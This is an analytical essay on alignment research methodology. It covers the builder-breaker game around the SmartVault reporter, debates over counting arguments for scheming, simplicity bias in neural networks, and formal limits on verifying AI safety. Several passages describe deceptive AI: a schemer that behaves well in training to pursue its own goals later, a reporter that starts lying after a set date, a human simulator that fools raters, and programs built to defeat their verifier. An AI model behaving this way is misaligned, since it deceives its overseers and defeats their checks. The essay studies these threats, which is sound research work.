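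Failure stories can come in infinite families too. For example, the vault's reporter might be honest until midnight on 1 January of some year *N* and then start to lie. There is one such story for every year from 2030 on, and data collected before 2030 can't refute any of them. A builder who tries to rule them out one year at a time will never finish. But if the builder can show that the reporter gets no information about the date, that rules out the whole class at once, because every story in it requires the reporter to know the date.

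The breaker might answer that the date could leak in through the camera, say from a newspaper in a guard's hand. That would be a good objection, and the builder would have to deal with it, but they would then be arguing about one leak rather than infinitely many years.

The number of stories matters less than the number of separate arguments the builder needs. There can be infinitely many stories whether or not the builder can finish. If all the plausible stories fall into five classes and one argument rules out each class, the builder finishes after five arguments, even if each class contains infinitely many stories. But if every argument leaves some plausible story with a different cause, the builder never finishes.

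### How much the tail weighs

A builder who cares about probabilities has another way to deal with an infinite list. Number the hypotheses about what training might produce, and give hypothesis *k* a *prior weight* of 2⁻ᵏ, meaning the probability assigned to it before seeing any data. The weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 1. All the hypotheses after the *k*-th together weigh

2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ + … = 2⁻ᵏ.

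All the hypotheses after the twentieth together weigh less than one in a million. Someone who can accept that much risk may stop after dealing with the first twenty. Under the worst-case standard, they can't stop there, because the proposal fails if hypothesis 21 is harmful and plausible.

These weights are only an example, but any way of spreading probability over an infinite list leaves a negligible tail, though it may start very late, because the total can't exceed 1. One well-known choice of weights comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which considers the computer programs that could have produced the data. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) explains that a program's probability in this theory falls exponentially with its length, so long programs get very little weight.

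A tail that was negligible before training can become important afterwards. Suppose the data refute the first 19 hypotheses, and hypothesis 20, with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, is the behaviour the designers want. If the data refute none of the later hypotheses, those also have a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰, so the designers have an even chance of getting something they did not want. They would have to eliminate hypotheses 21 to 30 as well to reduce that chance to about one in a thousand. The risk depends on the tail's weight relative to that of the intended behaviour, so the tail's original weight can be very misleading.

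Demski gave a related warning against dismissing counterexamples one at a time. A breaker's counterexample may be improbable, but it may be obvious that the breaker could produce many more like it, which could be "collectively too probable to dismiss". In the alarm example, if all 16,777,216 functions that fit the labels are equally likely, each wrong one has a probability of about 0.00000006. A builder could dismiss each wrong function as extremely unlikely and still be almost certain to end up with one of them.

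Demski thought the builder and breaker could play their game with probabilities as well as worst cases. A builder who considers a counterexample improbable should state the assumption that makes it so, and the breaker can then ask whether the whole family of similar counterexamples makes that assumption too doubtful. This seems a fair way to divide the work. The breaker has to explain why the family is large or likely, and the builder can't dismiss the family just because the one example given is strange.

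One commenter thought the game encourages researchers to take speculative dangers for granted until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part" of the possible solutions. He imagined rewarding an AI for approaching a diamond. The AI might come to model its own feedback, as the breaker fears, or the reward might strengthen a concept of diamonds that the AI already had. He wanted researchers to investigate which happens under which training conditions before abandoning the simple method. Demski answered that the builder is free to make that argument. The commenter's complaint still has some force, because counting the behaviours that fit the feedback does not show which of them training would produce.

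### The dispute over counting arguments

People who worry about AI have sometimes treated the number of ways to fail as evidence that failure is likely. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, set out such an argument in a report on *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue its own ends later. An AI needs fairly specific goals to behave well without scheming, but a schemer can have nearly any goal, because behaving well in training helps it pursue that goal later. There are therefore more possible schemers than well-behaved non-schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

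*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answered with a parody. A network that generalizes has to give particular answers on data it has not seen, while a network that only memorizes its training data can give any answers there. There are therefore more memorizers, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one. But networks usually generalize, so something must be wrong with the reasoning.

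Their example was a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. They calculated that about 10 to the power of 430,096,561 functions agree with all 992 answers, and that the share of those functions that were even 50% accurate on other problems was too small for standard software to compute. The network still learned to add. Networks can represent the bad functions, so an inability to do so doesn't explain this result. Tom Goldstein and colleagues had deliberately trained "poisoned" image classifiers that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new images.

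Belrose and Pope blamed the *principle of indifference*, the rule that outcomes deserve equal probability when nobody has a reason to favour one. It works for dice because people make them to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to all the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to balance on their corners. Belrose and Pope concluded that scheming was very unlikely to arise spontaneously and suggested a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less.

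The post's title overstates what the parody proves. The parody does show that nobody should count functions, weight them equally and treat the result as a forecast. But when Carlsmith commented on an early draft, he emphasized a looser version of his argument: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope replied that people once said the same about memorizing. We now have an explanation of sorts for why that prediction failed, but it is far from obvious that it also covers scheming, since a schemer could have learned a great deal about the world that generalizes well.

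Other critics said that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Many different programs compute the same function, and far more programs compute a simple function than a complex one. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* illustrates this with a one-kilobit program to which a kilobit of "dead code" that never runs is added. The dead code can be almost anything, so nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different two-kilobit programs do exactly the same thing. A program that needs all of its two kilobits has no room for such variations. Someone who counts programs will therefore expect simple functions and predict that networks generalize.

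Steven Byrnes made this case in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, crediting Evan Hubinger with the point about spare bits. He called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin" and thought they were still evidence against safe goals. He argued that an instruction to adopt whatever goal happens to be in memory is shorter than an instruction to be helpful, and that the adopted goal will probably be a bad one. Training would not remove that goal, he argued, because a capable schemer gives the right answers whatever its goal is. He granted that counting is also evidence against a network being able to deceive or plan at all, but he was assuming an AI powerful enough to have those abilities already.

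Another commenter asked what counting the possibilities added to the argument once they were weighted by simplicity. If a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible guess at its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The commenter also described a video game experiment by Langosco and colleagues. An AI was trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and it learned to go right instead of going for the coin. When the coin was elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training episodes, the AI learned to go for it, although astronomically many strange behaviours would also have matched those episodes.

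The coin game supports the builder's case, since a little extra data removed the failure without an endless series of new failures replacing it. It doesn't answer Byrnes's argument, because the AI in the game could not scheme. A schemer would have gone for the coin in every training episode, wherever the designers put it.

In May 2026 *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* restated the objection to indifference with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here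 until somebody says how the chord is drawn. Counting an AI's possible goals has the same problem, because the result depends on how one describes the space of goals.

A commenter objected that friendly goals occupy a tiny part of almost any space of possible goals. The post's author replied that, of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would give it legs, yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. The author still accepted that counting gives some evidence, but considered it weaker the less the method of counting resembles the way developers train the systems. That seems right, and it shifts attention to which functions training tends to find, which people can study.

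### What training tends to find

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied functions much like the vault's alarm, each with 7 input bits and so 128 possible inputs. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64, which left 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data, about 2 × 10¹⁹. A function picked uniformly at random from these predicted the test outputs no better than chance. The trained networks did much better when the function they had to learn was simple.

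Mingard and colleagues repeatedly set the parameters of untrained networks at random and recorded which function each network computed. They measured a function's complexity *K* by how well a compression algorithm could shorten the list of its outputs. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so nearly all functions are complex. But the probability of getting any particular function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. These two trends roughly cancel, so the total probability of all functions with complexity *K* did not grow with *K*, even though their number did.

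This is a numerical version of Demski's worry about improbable counterexamples. Each complex function is unlikely, but the number of them grows exponentially with *K*, so their total probability depends on which effect is stronger. Mingard and colleagues changed the balance by starting networks from more widely spread random parameters. Those networks still favoured simple functions, but too weakly to make up for the number of complex ones, and they generalized significantly worse on the simpler tasks. When the target function was very complex, both kinds of network did poorly.

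In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied larger networks, estimating the probability that randomly chosen parameters fall in the region around a trained network where behaviour stays almost the same. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, this probability was about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. They also compared ordinary and poisoned versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, and found that the region around the poisoned network was smaller by the end of training. They considered their results broadly consistent with the *volume hypothesis*, the idea that training mostly finds networks that generalize because these take up more of the space of possible parameters.

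Scherlis and Belrose did not know how close their estimates were to the true values, and said that confirming or refuting any version of the hypothesis would need more research. But if some version of it is right, counting helps to predict what training finds, as long as one counts parameter settings. That is closer to what Belrose's critics said in 2024 than to the title of her post with Pope. The figure for Pythia also shows why a builder can't dismiss a harmful network just because its probability is tiny. The network that training produced was just as improbable by the same measure, so only a comparison between networks that fit the data is informative.

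*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) links the smallest weight norm, or overall parameter size, that a network needs for a task to the task's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does it. According to the paper, Jacot had proved a closely related equivalence in 2025 between weight norm and the size of a logic circuit. These results make it easier to justify reasoning about networks as though they were programs, but they don't establish that ordinary training finds the smallest weights.

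A preference for simplicity can also produce failure stories. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) attributes *shortcut learning* to this preference. In shortcut learning, a network picks up an easy cue that happens to work in training, as the AI in the coin game did. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between how briefly a rule can be described and how briefly the data can be described with its help. A more complex rule is favored only when there is enough data. On this theory, more data can help by ruling out simple shortcuts, but beyond some point it can do harm by letting the network learn complex but unreliable cues. Networks followed the predicted sequence in tests on partly artificial data.

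These results give a builder good reason to ignore the vast majority of functions that fit the training data, the ones that answer at random on anything new. They don't solve the harder problem in the vault case, which is ruling out the human simulator. The simulator follows a rule, and nobody has shown that this rule is more complicated than the direct translator's.

### What an endless supply would require

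A breaker who argues from infinity therefore has more to prove. Under the worst-case standard, the breaker needs to show that for any finite set of arguments *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ the builder could give,

∃*s* (*s* is plausible, and none of *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ rules out *s*).

The fact that infinitely many hypotheses fit the training data does not show that the breaker will always have another plausible failure story. The three-sensor alarm is a counterexample, because one fact about the wiring ruled out all the breaker's stories. To show that the stories against a particular proposal can't be exhausted, the breaker would have to explain why each thing the builder can establish about the data, the network or the training fails to rule out another plausible cause of harm.

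Under a probabilistic standard, the breaker needs to show that the harmful hypotheses together still have too much weight relative to the intended behaviour after the builder's arguments. The research on simplicity helps a builder here, but it helps much less under a worst-case standard, because even an unlikely network counts there and the poisoned classifiers prove that badly generalizing networks exist.

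Even if a breaker proved that plausible failure stories always remain, reviewers might still run out of stories to offer, because the remaining ones might all involve behaviours too intricate for anyone to think of or describe. To go on finding stories forever, reviewers would also need a way to find, for each of the builder's arguments, a story that the argument does not rule out.

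## The comparison with proof search

Mathematicians know from long experience that a search for counterexamples might go on forever. Sometimes they end one by finding a counterexample and sometimes by proving that there is none. Let *F*(*s*) mean that *s* is a plausible failure story for some proposal. A builder who has run out of stories would like to know that

∀*s* ¬*F*(*s*),

in other words, that no *s* is a plausible failure story. One example refutes this claim. A million failed attempts to find an example don't prove it, unless somebody can show that they covered every possibility.

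Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, is a claim of this kind. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, turns it into a question about safety. His program goes through the even numbers and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays closed forever if and only if the conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so a guard could watch for a very long time without learning whether the safe will ever open. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps and the safe stayed closed. He also ran one based on the false claim that every square is below a million, and it opened the safe at step 1,001. A guard who stopped watching at step 1,000 would have had the same evidence about both programs.

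### Running two searches at once

The guard can do more than watch. A computer can look for a counterexample and a proof at the same time by taking turns.

1. Test whether 4 is a counterexample, then test whether the first string of symbols in an alphabetical list, shortest strings first, is a valid proof of the conjecture.
2. Do the same with 6 and the second string.
3. Carry on with 8 and the third string, and so on, until a test succeeds.

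A computer can check in a finite time whether a number is the sum of two primes and whether a text follows the rules of proof. If there is a counterexample or a proof, the computer will eventually reach it. The computer takes turns between the two searches because the first might never end, and then the second would never start.

But there may be neither a counterexample nor a proof. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. If Goldbach's conjecture is one of them, both searches go on forever. The conjecture would then be true, because if it were false, the first search would find a counterexample. This corresponds to a proposal that has no failure stories but also no argument that none exist. Nobody watching the computer could distinguish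 this case from a search that was about to succeed. Stronger axioms might allow a proof, but people would have to decide whether to trust them.

The first search also depends on recognizing a counterexample. Pérez-Acle contrasts the rule "never open the safe" with the rule "every customer eventually gets an answer". A customer who never gets an answer is a counterexample to the second rule, but waiting won't reveal this, because the answer might still come. He proves that no mechanical procedure can confirm every violation of the second rule, or every case of compliance. A builder's promise that the vault's AI will eventually report every theft is of this kind, so a breaker who correctly says the promise is false may be unable to show it by observation.

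### Alternating between an algorithm and a proof

Christiano's method reminded one reader of how Nancy Lynch described her work on distributed systems, in which networked computers have to cooperate even though messages arrive late and machines crash. Lynch and her colleagues alternated between looking for an algorithm that solves a problem and trying to prove that none exists, switching whenever they got stuck. She advised against working only on the impossibility proof, because the task might turn out to be possible. Her own guesses about whether a problem could be solved had been wrong about half the time.

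The reason one algorithm failed sometimes generalized to a limit on all algorithms, and the reason an impossibility proof failed sometimes suggested an algorithm. But in the mechanical search, testing 4 and 6 does nothing to improve the next attempt at a proof.

One of Lynch's best-known results, proved with Fischer and Paterson in 1985, concerns consensus, the problem of getting a network of processors to agree on a value. No algorithm can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous network, where messages can take arbitrarily long, if even one process may fail. According to The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), this settled a five-to-ten-year dispute, and researchers already knew how to solve the problem in synchronous networks. Lynch observed that system developers usually keep trying after somebody proves their goal impossible, and may settle for something slightly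 weaker, such as success with high probability. Researchers have found randomized algorithms for asynchronous consensus.

Christiano also works in both directions. If he has many stories about how particular algorithms fail and can't think of a new algorithm, he tries to combine the stories into a general one about why alignment might be impossible. He calls this a second "victory condition", since it could show what extra assumptions any working approach would need. With *S*(*p*, *w*) again meaning that proposal *p* is safe in world *w*, his two ways to win are

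∃*p* ∀*w* *S*(*p*, *w*) and ∀*p* ∃*w* ¬*S*(*p*, *w*).

The claim that a proposal has no failure story and the claim that every proposal has one are both universal, so examples can't establish either. A failure story rules out one proposal, but a thousand failed proposals don't prove that the next one will fail. Christiano needs a general argument to establish either claim.

He hopes that an impossibility result would identify a hard case, a single world in which every proposal fails. That claim, ∃*w* ∀*p* ¬*S*(*p*, *w*), is stronger than the claim that each proposal fails in some world. Suppose there were only two proposals, one that works only if AIs think in roughly human concepts and one that works only if they don't. Neither is safe in every plausible world, so alignment would be impossible by the worst-case standard, but there is no single world in which both fail. Engineers who could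 find out how their AI thinks could choose the proposal that works.

If Christiano runs out of failure stories first, he expects that "the game kind of flips around" and the search for a safety argument begins. If researchers don't find a strong argument, they have to keep looking for either a failure story or a better argument, and should give applied work a higher priority. He suspects that an algorithm that gets this far would at least have the right basic shape.

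Christiano starts looking for a general safety argument only after the search for failure stories has stalled, while the computer in the Goldbach example searches for both a proof and a counterexample from the start. Christiano's order saves effort as long as proposals break quickly. But in Lynch's experience, failed proofs can point to a counterexample, so there is reason to attempt the safety argument earlier, even for a proposal that will probably break.

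### Whether the record of theory carries over

Christiano was optimistic partly because he thought that, in almost all of mathematics and theoretical computer science, theorists either solve a problem or work out why they can't. He considered problems as hard as P versus NP surprisingly rare. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. He pointed out that researchers have learned something about why even this question is so hard to settle.

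He also saw the imprecision of the problem statement as a big reason to be more sceptical about alignment. Nobody has defined what counts as a plausible story or listed the assumptions about reality that an algorithm may use. Still, he did not think full precision was what made theoretical problems soluble, and he felt there was a precise problem to be found here.

Lynch's account partly supports him. In her experience, researchers usually need several attempts to state a problem correctly. They may make the statement so strong that the task is trivially impossible, for example by requiring a system to grant every request for a resource without requiring anyone to give the resource back. Or they may make it so weak that a trivial algorithm satisfies it. It is therefore normal to start with a vague question, and working on proofs helps make it precise.

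But Lynch also insisted that the problems be crisp and simple. She thought it very hard to prove directly that nobody can build something as complicated as a full distributed operating system, and advised researchers to extract small prototype problems first. The good record comes mostly from those prototypes. Academics also tend to choose problems that look tractable, as Christiano noted in another context, so their success rate probably overstates the chance of solving a problem chosen for its importance.

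Eliciting latent knowledge looks like a reasonable prototype. Lynch thought impossibility proofs were unusually easy in her field because they all rest on one powerful limitation: a process that receives the same information in two situations will behave the same way in both. The human raters in the SmartVault have a similar limitation, which the human simulator exploits. They give the same label to the same video whether or not the diamond is there. Somebody could plausibly settle a precise version of that problem one way or the other. The record gives much less reason to expect this for the claim that no plausible failure story exists, because nobody has yet stated that claim in a form that could be proved.

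### A loop that can certify its answer

The closest formal model of the builder and breaker is *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, a method for writing programs automatically that Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, describe it as a dialogue between a learner, which proposes programs, and an oracle, which answers questions about them. If the oracle is a *verifier*, which can check a program against its specification, the dialogue is the loop computer scientists use for statements of the form ∃*p* ∀*w* *S*(*p*, *w*). The learner proposes a program that fits all the examples so far, and any counterexample to it is added to the examples. The loop ends when the verifier establishes that the proposed program has no counterexamples.

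Suppose the program controls an alarm with two sensors, one for an open door and one for a staff badge. There are four possible sensor patterns, and the alarm either rings or stays silent for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 candidate rules. The specification is that the alarm should ring only if the door is open and nobody has shown a badge.

| Round | The learner proposes to ring | The verifier's counterexample | Rules left |
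|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Door open, no badge: should ring | 8 |
| 2 | Always | Door shut, no badge: should be silent | 4 |
| 3 | Whenever the door is open | Door open, badge shown: should be silent | 2 |
| 4 | If exactly one sensor is on | Door shut, badge shown: should be silent | 1 |
| 5 | If the door is open and there is no badge | None exists | 1 |

Each counterexample here halves the number of remaining rules. Even if each one had eliminated only the rule it refuted, the loop would have found a correct rule or eliminated all 16 within 16 rounds. Jha and Seshia relate the number of counterexamples needed to the *teaching dimension*, the smallest number of examples with which a teacher can single out any rule in the class. It is four for this alarm, so a learner can finish with fewer than four counterexamples only by a lucky guess.

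The loop can certify its answer because the verifier can check all four patterns. Jha and Seshia distinguish two kinds of query. In a *counterexample query*, the verifier returns a counterexample if it can find one and a blank if it can't. In a *correctness query*, it confirms the program if the program is correct and always produces a counterexample if it is not. A human breaker can answer only the first kind of query about an alignment proposal, so twenty reviewers who give up without finding a failure have not confirmed that the proposal is correct.

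With infinitely many candidates, the loop may never end, even if the verifier is perfect. Suppose the builder keeps making claims of the form "no number exceeds *n*". The builder claims that no number exceeds 10, and the breaker answers 11. The builder raises the limit to 11, and the breaker answers 12. The breaker can continue forever without ingenuity, because adding one to the limit defeats every claim of that form. But adding one also proves that every number has a larger one. If the builder notices this and claims that instead, the breaker has no counterexample and the loop ends.

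A builder who repeatedly loses to the same move should therefore look for a different kind of proposal instead of another repair. A breaker who keeps winning with one move may be close to Christiano's second victory condition, and could try to state the move as a general argument.

For infinite classes, Jha and Seshia study *learning in the limit*, which requires only that the learner eventually settle on a correct program and never change it. The learner may meet this standard without ever detecting that it has. An alignment researcher could likewise have a proposal that is already safe and no way to tell that it is.

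They also prove that the choice of counterexamples can matter. A learner with unlimited memory can master no more programs when it always receives the smallest counterexample than when it receives arbitrary ones. But it can master fewer if every counterexample has to be smaller than some correct example it has already seen. With limited memory, the comparison is less clear, and the restriction helps with some programs. They liken the restriction to the industrial practice of simulating a system only for about as long as its known good runs last. An alignment team would be taking a similar risk if it tested its AI only in situations no more complicated than the ones the team already understood, though the theorem is about learning programs.

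Another version of the method suits cases where full verification takes a lot of work. The learner looks for two different programs that fit all the examples and an input on which they disagree. Someone then supplies the right answer for that input, which eliminates at least one of the two. In the SmartVault, the direct translator and the human simulator both fit the training data, but they give different answers when a perfectly faked picture hides a theft. The method fails there because no human can tell whether the diamond is in the room.

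### Rice's theorem and programs that defeat their checkers

Some writers argue that nobody could ever build a verifier for AI systems like the one for the alarm. They usually rely on *Rice's theorem*, which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. Such a property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property. "Never produces a harmful output" is such a property.

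Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the reasoning with an adversarial program. Suppose a verifier *V* could tell whether any given program is aligned. Then somebody could write a program *M*′ that runs *V* on its own code, produces a harmful output if *V* classifies it as aligned, and behaves well if *V* classifies it as misaligned. *V* is wrong either way, so no such verifier exists. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, had reached a similar result through the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. They consider a program that runs another computation and does harm only if that computation stops. Anyone who could always tell whether such programs were harmless could also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved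 impossible.

It is easy to conclude too much from this. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable and unpredictable behaviour. But Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs:

¬∃*V* ∀*p* (*V* is right about *p*).

Hardness results about programs in general do not rule out a proof about the one program someone intends to run. For example, anyone who reads a program that prints "hello" and stops can see why it is harmless. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is pessimistic about alignment in general, but it treats the hardness results only as limits on a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended conditions, and accepts that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to verify.

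The builder needs only one good proposal and can choose it because it is easy to reason about. Pérez-Acle makes a similar point about a gatekeeper who decides which programs may run. The gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program that must be admitted and none that is forbidden, and so doesn't have to classify every program. The software that vets extensions to an operating system's kernel works roughly this way, admitting only programs it can prove safe.

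The drawback is that every reliable list of safe programs leaves some out. Pérez-Acle constructs an example, a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under the gatekeeper's rules and opens the safe if it finds one. Reliable rules can't certify this program, since it would then open the safe. The search therefore never succeeds and the safe stays closed, so the program is safe even though the rules can't certify it.

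These adversaries are not yet failure stories in the sense of the ELK game. A breaker who presented *M*′ would have to explain why the builder's training would produce a program that runs the verifier on itself and contradicts the result. In Pérez-Acle's experiments, ordinary programs caused much less trouble. He generated 2.2 million short programs at random and found that 1.6% of them were unsafe. A test covering only eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest he tried. A test covering 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length he tried. He warned that nothing about deployed AI agents can be inferred from these rates. An AI that could model its overseers well enough to pass their tests might resemble the adversaries more than the random programs.

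### Building from parts with known properties

Melo and colleagues accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary programs and propose to avoid such programs. They would start with a finite set of models and operations proved to be aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. This yields infinitely many systems whose alignment follows from how they were built.

Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to halt. A simple neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always halts. If the input has *L* bits, a computer could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs, which is about a million for 20 bits but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. They therefore suggest a method that takes less computation: run a *judge function* on each output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless default. The system is then aligned by construction, provided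 that the judge function is correct.

Melo and colleagues take the judge as given and admit that defining it is the main practical difficulty. In the SmartVault, the judge would have to determine whether the diamond was still in the room, so the proposal assumes a solution to the problem that Christiano and colleagues were trying to solve. Melo and colleagues also state that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned.

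Loops can take away even that guarantee. A language model that produces one word at a time halts after each word, but an agent that keeps calling the model until it judges its task complete may never halt. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state. Such limits make verification possible, but it can still take a lot of computation. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) finds that even for very narrow networks run repeatedly on their own outputs, verification gets harder as the time limit loosens, from NP-hard, for which no efficient general method is known, up to undecidable. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about what programs do within *T* steps must itself run for roughly *T* steps on some of them. He wrote a program to defeat each of eight checkers, and only the checker that simulated all *T* steps got its program right.

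Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) is the most direct reply to Melo and colleagues. He grants that a computer can decide whether a single fixed, finite system is safe, though this may be hopelessly slow in the worst case. But by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds across all finite systems, and he thinks an AI that rewrites itself needs a guarantee that broad. He also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification and proves that for some ways of rewriting programs, no algorithm can always tell whether a safe program will still be safe after the next rewrite. He concludes that a system's continued safety can be certified only once the system has stopped changing what it computes.

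This conclusion goes beyond the theorem, which again concerns arbitrary programs. Suppose an AI may change itself only when a fixed, reliable checker has verified a proof that the change preserves safety. If the AI starts out safe, it stays safe through any number of changes, and it need not stop evolving. Gumbau Mezquita would answer that such an AI has given up some generality, and he lists a requirement for proofs among the sacrifices needed for containment. That is fair, but how much the AI loses depends on how many useful changes lack a proof, which we can't infer from undecidability alone.

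### No mechanical test of plausibility

The comparison with proof search fails because a computer can test a number, a formal proof or an alarm rule, but nobody has a procedure for testing whether a failure story is plausible.

Let *f* be a fully detailed failure story and *d* a line of reasoning that might expose a contradiction between *f* and what people know about the world. A plausible failure story exists if

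∃*f* ∀*d* (*d* exposes no contradiction in *f*).

So even a single counterexample depends on a claim about all lines of reasoning. One good example would still refute the builder's claim, but the breaker can't prove that an example is good, because the next question might expose a flaw, as happened with Christiano's story about an AI that simulates atoms. His limit on the number of questions is a convention that lets the game continue, but it will sometimes end an argument wrongly.

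Such mistakes can ruin the synthesis loop. Jha and Seshia allow the oracle to be a human but assume that all its answers are correct. Suppose the verifier in the alarm example mistakenly believes the alarm should stay silent when the door is open and nobody has shown a badge. The learner first proposes an alarm that never rings. The verifier accepts it, and the loop ends after one round with a useless alarm. Breakers can likewise approve a dangerous proposal if they wrongly dismiss a story, and may reject a good one if they accept an incoherent story.

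The builder can't safely discard rejected proposals either. A counterexample to a mathematical conjecture remains a counterexample, but new knowledge can make a failure story implausible, and then the proposal it defeated is worth reconsidering. New knowledge can also make a story plausible again after everyone had dismissed it.

The search for an argument that no story exists has the same weakness, because people have to judge whether an informal argument is convincing. Researchers can avoid this for parts of the problem by stating them formally, for instance by specifying a kind of training data and asking which reporter scores best on it. Mathematicians can then settle that question, though somebody still has to judge whether the real system matches the formal one. For the parts that remain informal, two players who disagree about whether the latest story is plausible also disagree about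 whether the search for a failure story is over.

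## Whether added constraints leave fewer failure stories

Each detail a builder settles rules out some failure stories, so even if nobody can test plausibility mechanically, the builder might hope that enough detail will leave the breaker with few stories or none. But in Christiano's experience, failure stories become easier to tell as an algorithm becomes more concrete. Both claims can be true, because fewer stories may fit a proposal even as it becomes easier to find one that defeats it.

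### Fewer stories that are easier to find

Suppose the builder proposes to protect the diamond with an electric lock and hasn't yet decided whether the lock will use mains power or a battery. The breaker has three failure stories: a thief cuts the mains, the battery runs flat, or a thief steals the key.

| Proposal | Stories that fit some version of it | Stories that defeat every version of it |
|---|---|---|
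| An electric lock | Mains cut, flat battery, stolen key | Stolen key |
| An electric lock on mains power | Mains cut, stolen key | Mains cut, stolen key |

When the builder chooses mains power, the number of stories that fit the proposal falls from three to two. But the number that defeat it outright rises from one to two, because the builder can no longer answer the story about the mains by promising to use a battery.

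The same thing happens in general. Let *A* be the set of algorithms that fit the proposal so far, and let *F*(*a*) be the set of plausible failure stories for one fully specified algorithm *a*. The two columns of the table are then

⋃ *F*(*a*) and ⋂ *F*(*a*), taken over all *a* in *A*.

Adding a detail removes algorithms from *A*, so the union cannot grow and the intersection cannot shrink. They become equal when *A* contains a single algorithm.

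To reject a vague idea, a breaker needs a failure story from the intersection, meaning one that defeats every version of the idea. In the process Christiano and colleagues describe, the builder first offers a high-level idea, and the breaker looks for a counterexample to the whole category of strategies based on it. If the breaker has trouble, the builder fills in details to make the breaker's job easier. A story that defeats every version still applies whatever details the builder adds, so finding one early saves a lot of work. But if even one version is safe, the intersection is empty and the breaker can't reject the category.

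None of this applies when the builder replaces a component. Switching from mains power to a battery removes the story in which the mains fails but adds one in which the battery goes flat. Adding a component can also introduce a new story, since a backup battery might catch fire. A builder who keeps repairing a proposal in this way has no guarantee that the failure stories will ever run out.

If the designers add a line to an AI's objective that penalizes some bad behaviour, they replace the old objective with a different one, and the AI may do things it would never have done before. This is easy to mistake for adding a detail to the old objective, because the specification is only one line longer.

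### Adding detail to the story

The breaker's stories need detail too, and some of them fail when it is added. Christiano's story about imitative generalization is the clearest case. The proposal is meant for questions that people can't judge, where a model trained on human answers might generalize from them badly. According to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, humans would do the generalizing instead, as if they had learned from all the data the model has seen, and the model would only imitate them on questions like those in its training. The post describes this as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Christiano likewise treated it as a family of algorithms that differ in how they represent models of the world and which models they initially favour.

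His story about the AI that simulates atoms has five steps.

1. The AI models the world atom by atom and predicts what people do by simulating the atoms they consist of.
2. The data it has to predict are easy to read off the simulation, because they are just the contents of a simulated computer.
3. The search looks for a model that is simple and predicts the data well.
4. An explanation of how atoms relate to diamonds or people would make the model longer without improving any prediction.
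5. The search therefore picks a model without that explanation, and humans can't use it to find out what happened to the diamond.

Step 4 is the important one. Suppose the search scores a model by its fit to the data minus its length, both in bits. If the explanation adds *h* bits to the length and improves the fit by *g* bits, the search keeps it only when *g* > *h*. In the story *g* is zero, so the search drops the explanation however short it is.

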